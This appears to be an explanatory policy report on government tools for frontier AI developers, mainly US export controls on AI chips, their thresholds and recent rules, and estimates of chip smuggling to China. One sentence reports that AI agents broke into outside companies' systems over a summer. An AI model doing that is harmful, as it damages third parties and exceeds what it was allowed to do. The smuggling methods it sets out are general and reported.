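# Government policy tools for frontier AI developers: export controls, baseline safety rules and worker transition support

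## What governments can act on, and how the three tools differ

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have three main tools for shaping what these companies build and its effects. Export controls restrict sales of chips, and sometimes models, to foreign buyers. Baseline safety rules set minimum legal duties for developers, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Worker transition support gives money, training or job search help to people whose work AI takes over. Most of the relevant law is American because most frontier developers and chip designers are American. But the EU has its own safety statute, and the whole industry depends on two firms outside the US, one Dutch and one Taiwanese.

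### Building and running a model

Frontier models require specialised chips, data centres to house them, electricity and skilled staff. Governments find knowledge much harder to measure or restrict than hardware shipments, because staff take it with them when they change jobs and share it in published papers. The other inputs are physical and have grown very fast. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in power terms. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, the last of which would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

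The chips are used both to train a model and to run it. Training starts with a very large set of arbitrary numbers. The computer runs text through them, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. The final numbers are called the model weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses these weights to answer requests without changing them. A developer pays for training once per model, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments, and a smaller part to final training runs.

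Lawmakers usually measure the size of a model by the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training it. A common approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text

A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes "systemic risk", and below the 10^26 in California's frontier AI statute of 2025. An Nvidia H100, the industry's standard chip for comparison, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of that peak, would need a little over 100 days. OpenAI had the equivalent of some 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the same 40%, all of them together would finish the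 run in less than a day, though no developer would use all its chips on one run. A FLOP threshold is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it goes out of date quickly.

A model's weights are stored as a file. At two bytes per weight, the file for the model in the example takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and anyone who has it can run the model if they have enough chips. Most American frontier developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, and they cannot then take the model back or stop users from training the safeguards out of it. How far open models trail the best closed ones depends partly on the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, put the gap at 12 points on the new version of its Intelligence Index, up from 3.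 The new version relies more on questions that developers cannot see in advance, so the change of test may explain some of the widening. The open-weight models near the top of that ranking, from the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, are all Chinese.

### A short supply chain

Very few firms work at each step between raw silicon and a finished model. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The credit insurer Atradius lists ASML, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the chip designer Nvidia as the industry's main dependencies. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication.

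A working AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a form of advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. In 2025 four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of advanced processor output, so memory and packaging were the bottleneck that year. A country that could make advanced processors would still be short of AI chips until it could also produce the memory and do the packaging.

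Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designed the chips behind over 60% of all AI computing capacity, and that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies like these. The table shows the capacity available to the five largest US developers, whether owned or rented, in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines this unit by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips.

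| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide, especially for Google and Meta, because outsiders have to guess how a parent company divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and other uses. Even so, the top developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although Epoch AI expects their share to rise.

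*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* concludes that governments can use computing power to see who is developing AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules, because it is easy to measure and comes from a handful of suppliers. The paper adds that whether such a policy does more good than harm could depend on the details of its design. The argument is strong for chips but weaker for model weights, which anyone can copy. It hardly applies to jobs, because the employers who replace staff with AI are spread across the whole economy and don't all depend on one supplier the way advanced chipmakers depend on ASML.

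### What each tool acts on

Suppose an American developer trains a model that can do most of the work of a call centre. Export controls affect whether a Chinese rival can get the chips to train a comparable model, but they do not regulate how the American developer tests or releases its own. Safety rules do, and depending on the statute, they also apply to foreign developers that sell into the same market. Of the three tools, only worker support helps the call-centre staff, and it usually places no requirements on the developer or the model.

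The three tools overlap in places. Selling weights abroad could fall under both an export control and a safety rule, and some proposals for workers would also affect AI developers. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) sets out responses to three levels of disruption, triggered mainly by the unemployment rate. Most of the responses are payments, accounts and training, but at around 10% unemployment Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to manage how quickly firms displace workers. Unlike ordinary unemployment insurance, such a policy would affect demand for the developers' products.

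### Who holds the powers, and in what legal form

The US Congress gave the executive branch standing authority over exports through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on licences. Safety rules have come mostly from the states, particularly California and New York. As of 1 December 2026, the main federal safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision in the House. Congress creates and funds the national worker support programmes, while the states run unemployment insurance, many of them on old computer systems that could not keep up with claims during the pandemic.

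The EU divides the work differently, between its own institutions and its member states. It has a common list of sensitive goods, but national governments issue most export licences, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML can export a machine. The EU has a larger role in safety, where the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Member states are mainly responsible for unemployment benefits and retraining, though a modest EU fund adds money after large layoffs.

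A government can write any of these policies as a statute or, where a statute already gives an agency the power, as an agency rule. A statute needs a legislature's vote and stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. (The AI Act is formally a "regulation", which in EU usage means a statute that binds directly in every member state.) An agency can move faster, and BIS may issue export rules without first taking public comment, but an agency can also reverse itself. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lawmakers who want tighter controls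 to outlast a change of policy are therefore seeking a statute. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, as Lau and colleagues describe it, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them remotely.

A voluntary accord has neither kind of force behind it. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release, and no court could have held them to it. Such promises are quick to obtain, and sometimes they become a template for later law. Their weakness is competition. Anthropic makes the point about slowing the displacement of workers, where a firm that holds back alone gives up the market to those that do not. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless called for a voluntary global slowdown in model development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while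 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The best AI models are improving quickly and have begun to speed up the development of their successors. The top score on the Artificial Analysis index was 58 in late October, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), with most of the acceleration due to AI. Outsiders can't easily check this finding because Anthropic redacted a majority of the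 evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. Models seem less capable at ordinary work. Hong (2026) tested six of them on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate how long a task AI can manage in practice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concede in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Governments therefore have to decide with poor measurements of what AI can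 do, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and while forecasts of job loss still range from modest to severe.

### Three tests

Tools this different need to be judged by common standards. The most demanding standard is how much a tool changes compared with what would have happened without it. Official activity is a poor guide to this. Lau and colleagues note that licensing records released in November by a House committee chairman show the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then. Refusals can also mislead, because the buyer may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy from Huawei instead. The control's effect is only the computing power that the buyer fails to replace. The effect of safety rules is hard to isolate because several developers published safety plans before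 any law required one. Many workers who retrain would have found a job without the course, so an evaluation needs a comparison group that did not take it.

Who pays for a policy matters as much as the total cost, and some costs never appear in a public budget. Taxpayers fund most worker support. An export control costs the government little beyond enforcement salaries, but the chip designer loses sales and may lose a market permanently. Safety rules make developers pay for audits and paperwork, though they can pass some of that expense on to customers. Delaying a useful model is also a loss.

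Political feasibility is the chance that a measure becomes law and then survives the next change of government. Judgements about it go out of date within weeks. As of 1 December 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported putting chip restrictions into the annual defence authorisation act (NDAA). The FRONTIER Act's prospects were weaker because its Democratic author was considering going ahead without her Republican partner. Democrats take over both chambers in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

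## How export controls on AI chips work

Suppose a company in Beijing orders 1,000 Nvidia H200s. Nvidia cannot deliver them without a licence from BIS, even though TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and another contractor in Asia may build the servers. BIS's decision depends on tests in the Export Administration Regulations, which it writes under the 2018 Act. The tests concern the item, its destination, the user and the use, and they can produce quite different results for transactions that would give the same company the same computing power.

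### From order to licence

An exporter first checks whether US rules cover the item. They cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and some goods made abroad, including the H200 chip. The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a classification number. AI chips above a set performance level come under entry 3A090, and the servers that contain them come under 4A090.

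Whether a listed item needs a licence can depend on where it is going. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5 contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS treats Macau the same way. Listed AI chips need a licence to go to any of these places.

Some controls depend on the buyer or use rather than the destination. Since October 2023 BIS has required a licence for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. Without this rule, a Chinese firm could take delivery at a subsidiary in Malaysia. Exporters also need licences to send even ordinary goods to companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, and further controls apply to military, intelligence and weapons uses. Not asking questions doesn't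 protect an exporter, because the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable.

An exporter must apply for a license unless a written exception applies. BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and a joint committee considers any disagreement. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse the application, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve it. Case-by-case review has no default outcome, so the administration in office has a great deal of discretion.

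A Beijing company's order for 1,000 Nvidia chips would get case-by-case review if Nvidia met the conditions of a January 2026 rule. If the company wanted the chips delivered to its own data centre in Malaysia instead, the presumption of denial would apply, because the January rule relaxed the standard only for end users in China and Macau. If the company rented the chips from a Malaysian operator, the common reading until November 2026 was that nobody needed a licence for the rental.

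### How BIS measures a chip

The list entry for AI chips depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed with precision:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula, so TPP is just the advertised rate in trillions times the number of bits. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 a rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs at half the rate and the answer is the same. (Makers also advertise a doubled rate for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros. BIS ignores it.)

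The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

The first BIS rule, of October 2022, had no density test. It listed a chip if it scored at least 4,800 on what is now TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. It kept the China-wide licence requirement, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes. The new rule listed a data-centre chip if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Without the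 density tests, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the main limit, into one powerful system.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below the new thresholds. Its commonly reported rate of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a TPP of 2,368 and, if the chip is as large as the H100, a density of 2.9. The table applies each rule's thresholds to four Nvidia chips as though all four had existed at the time.

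| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2026 limits for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Not listed | Not listed | Within |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Listed | Listed | Within |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Listed | Listed | Within |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | about 8,000 | Listed | Listed | Exceeds both |

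The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, but both chips have the same TPP. This is a weakness in the measure because a model generating text has to read its weights from memory for each new token, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic does. The H20 has faster memory than the H100 and was therefore much better at running models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government dealt with this by telling Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence, without changing the published thresholds.

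### Chips made abroad, and the machines that make them

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made in Taiwan. A foreign-made item meets the rule's production test if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of American technology. Each version of the rule also specifies the items and destinations it covers. Leading foundries all use American machines for etching, deposition or inspection, and chip designers depend on American design software, so almost all advanced chips meet the production test. The version for AI chips applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS kept this scope in November. A covered chip stays covered after it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according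 to the National Law Review (2026).

This gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a way to stop a Chinese company from designing its own AI chip and having a foreign foundry make it. The foundry may not know what a chip is for, and the designer has an incentive to understate its performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can rebut this presumption if the designer has approved or authorised status, or in other permitted ways, such as by showing that the chip has too few transistors.

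The November 2026 rule removed two of the ways to rebut the presumption for designers from China and some other countries. It also requires a licence to send covered chips to any destination if their designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised". Some of the burden falls on friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised", so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

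China can also try to make its own chips, and the controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to slow this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the same rule added a control on high-bandwidth memory.

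American equipment makers dominate several steps of chipmaking, but ASML is Dutch, and Japanese companies are strong in coating, cleaning and etching. The United States has so far left the Dutch and Japanese governments to control their own companies. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. In September 2023 it added a licence requirement for the more capable deep ultraviolet machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer exposes the same layer several times. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023. In return, the United States exempted equipment exported from either country when it expanded its jurisdiction in December 2024. This avoids a dispute with two allies, but it lets the Dutch and Japanese governments decide what to restrict, and their lists do not match the American one exactly. They also restrict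 maintenance of machines already in China less tightly than Washington would like.

### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some sales to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must have been on commercial sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The two limits seem to be based on existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside Nvidia's H200, has a TPP of 20,919 by the National Law Review's estimate, while Nvidia's B200 is far above both limits.

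Being under the limits only makes an application eligible for consideration. The applicant must also certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users. Volume is also capped at 50% of what the company has shipped to American customers. The rule's introduction applies this percentage to shipments of the product, whereas the regulation itself applies it to their aggregate TPP. The two measures are equivalent for a single model, since every unit has the same TPP.

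The ceiling depends on a chip's cumulative shipments to American customers, so a popular chip can be exported in very large numbers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers between the chip's launch and the date of the application, total exports to China and Macau could reach 500,000. That would give China almost a third as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Once American buyers have moved on to newer chips, the ceiling barely rises.

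The applicant must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, and must verify that the buyer won't share model weights trained on the chips with users not disclosed in the application. No military or Entity List party may have the chips or use them remotely.

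Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample from each batch. Because the case-by-case standard applies only to exports from the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China. This route also suits the U.S. government's plan to take a share of H200 sales.

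Some of these conditions are much easier to verify than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can compare shipment figures with Nvidia's accounts. But BIS must rely largely on a Chinese buyer's word about how the chips will be used two years later, and that word is passed on by an exporter who wants the sale. BIS reserves the right to check certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect anything inside China.

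### From country tiers to remote access

The Biden administration had tried a much broader approach in January 2025, when it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence for AI chips worldwide, then relaxed the requirement by tier. The top tier, made up of the United States and 18 close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, could have imported chips almost freely. The bottom tier, made up of the D:5 countries and Macau, would have remained under a presumption of denial. The middle tier included all other countries, well over 100 of them, such as Switzerland, India and Poland. Each could have imported about 790 million TPP under the general allocation through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

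The rule would have eased the limits for small orders and approved companies. A single customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. A cloud company with the highest approval could have built in the middle tier without drawing on the host country's allocation. In exchange, it could have placed no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies with this approval would also have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule also controlled model weights.

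Allied governments and chipmakers objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it had no replacement ready. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the largest importers of American AI chips. The National Law Review adds that some of those chips were probably being sent on to China.

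The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires anyone supplying listed chips or servers to a data centre abroad to apply for a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5 access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With B200s, it takes 334 chips.

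This is very little computing power by the standards of frontier AI. The training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP calculated earlier would take 758 H100s almost four years at 40% of their peak. A low threshold makes sense if BIS wants to catch capacity that a customer has spread over many places. For the same reason, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work as a single system, even if the link is only digital. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the limit, with 12.7 million TPP.

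A supplier must obtain the data centre's customer screening records, including who owns or controls the companies that rent there. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also applies where a non-Chinese customer uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. It makes an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, which would include those used by a shopping site or a social media feed, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement.

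The rule does not cover computing power inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is not using exported chips, so it does not need a licence, according to the National Law Review's reading of the text. American cloud companies keep that business, but their data centres in Malaysia or Ireland have to apply the new checks.

The rule also requires a licence for shipping listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use, because BIS considers diversion from these countries more likely. BIS can add other countries to the list. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Other law firms' summaries do not, perhaps because exports to the Emirates'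 country group already required licences before the AI Diffusion Rule. Compared with the tiers, the new list leaves most countries free to buy chips, but it also leaves more countries through which a determined buyer could try to divert them.

### Whether BIS can regulate a rental

The November rule has an uncertain legal basis. The 2018 Act gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and someone who rents a chip remotely receives no item. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations. BIS also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill has not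 become law, and that BIS's support for it implied that the agency thought it needed a new statute.

BIS now presents the duty as a control on chips. Suppliers have long needed licences when they know that a customer will use an item for a forbidden purpose, and BIS says that a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one is itself a "transfer" within a country. This argument is fairly convincing when a supplier ships new servers to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese customers. It is much less convincing when an operator in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully two years ago signs up a new customer, because the chips stay where they are and keep the same owner.

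Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not get one may "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat may still work, because an operator that ignores the deadline risks being unable to buy the next generation of chips.

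BIS has gone further and claimed that much of this trade was illegal all along. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. According to BIS, that phrase has always covered a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, and companies in breach should now report themselves. This reading is hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014, and many operators relied on the narrower one. The 2018 Act also makes the rule harder to challenge in court, because it exempts BIS from the statute under which courts ordinarily review agency rules. A challenger would have to argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers or violated the constitution.

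### What Congress may add

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced on 30 April, would put limits on chip sales into statute. It would cover roughly the chips on the October 2023 list, plus any data-centre chip with fast memory or links. A memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second is enough, so the H20 would be covered. BIS would have to send each proposed licence for China to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, with certifications that the sale would not help China's military or erode the American lead in computing power. Existing licences would end when the Act became law. BIS would then have to refuse all new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for AI competition with China.

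The bill sets a further category of "restricted" chips at a TPP of 21,000, or a density of 21 combined with a TPP of at least 1,600. Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed these thresholds, while the H200 falls just short. Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is restricted at the much lower October 2023 thresholds, which would prevent Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just under the limit, as it did with the H20. Representative Brian Mast's House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require BIS to deny every licence for restricted chips. It would also exempt "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements when they install chips abroad, except in embargoed countries, as long as most of their computing power stays in the United States.

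Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. The House committee's January 2026 version barred Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). In November, Lau and colleagues described the revised bill as a permanent bar, and in early December the journalist Maggie Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months. The April text suggests that these last two accounts could both be right, because it lets BIS change the technical thresholds, but only from 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress. If the final version has a similar clause with a shorter wait, the ban would have no end date, but BIS could eventually raise the threshold and allow Blackwell sales. Eastland reports that the new version also restricts remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which should remove at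 least some of the doubt about BIS's authority.

The MATCH Act would stop leaving the Dutch and Japanese governments to set their own limits on chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with the main allies for a set period. After that, the administration would have to impose extraterritorial controls on foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. According to Eastland, the latest changes would instead require them to get American permission. This is a concession because lithography machines need regular maintenance, and a ban would have gradually disabled equipment that Chinese foundries already own.

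Negotiators have agreed to attach both bills to the NDAA, along with the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking the location of exported chips. The House passed its own version of the NDAA on 22 July 2026, but both chambers still have to approve a common text before it goes to the president. As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released that text, though Eastland's sources expected its release within days.

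## How chip controls are evaded and enforced

Most smuggled AI chips start out in a sale that looks lawful. For example, a company in Malaysia orders servers from a distributor and names itself as the user. Until November 2026, it could generally do this without a licence. After delivery, it relabels the servers, ships them to China and shuts down before anyone asks where they went. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once. Some smugglers label the boxes as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

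Larger operations can use a real cloud company as a front. The company buys thousands of chips directly from a server maker, installs some in its own data centre and sends the rest to China. This is harder to detect, because an inspector who visits will find a working business. Smugglers can also fool inspectors about what is in the racks. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 cites a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

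Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of smuggled chips, so dealers can advertise them openly. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings.

A Chinese company can get the same computing power without smuggling by renting chips abroad, which was widely considered legal before the November 2026 rule on remote access. The industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia tells its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, but Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose who their users are. The smuggling estimates below exclude rented computing power.

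### How many chips have been smuggled

Smuggling was probably small at first. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. For 2024, its median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated the total many times, drawing a random value for each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, from a set range, and looked at the spread of results.

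Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, putting the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and comparable to what SpaceXAI had at the time. Epoch AI averaged two calculations to produce the estimate.

One calculation starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing, according to indictments and news reports. It lowers this number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment affects the result most: each known chip represents four smuggled chips if investigators detect 25% of smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, but only 1.25 if they detect 80%. The median estimate is 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Almost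 90% of the chips in the starting number come from two cases, Megaspeed and a group linked to the server maker Supermicro, and no court has ruled on either.

The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both inputs are very uncertain. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips, and gets a median estimate of 700,000 chips for the whole period.

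An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate builds on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS, so these sources do not independently confirm one another. Customs records are a better separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and involves the product that smugglers would be moving.

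The newest and highest estimate is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Either would be more computing power than the top of Epoch AI's range. However, the conversion assumes that the gigawatts cover only the chips. If SemiAnalysis also counted power for cooling and the rest of the server, the number of chips would be lower. Its estimate may also include smuggling in 2026, which Epoch AI's does not. The SemiAnalysis estimate is a reason to think that Epoch AI's median could be too low, but it is not a good replacement for that median.

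### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. It had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by 2025, and news reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, call it the largest importer in South-East Asia. The main allegation is that many of these chips are missing. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted servers with only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips does not prove that any went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls.

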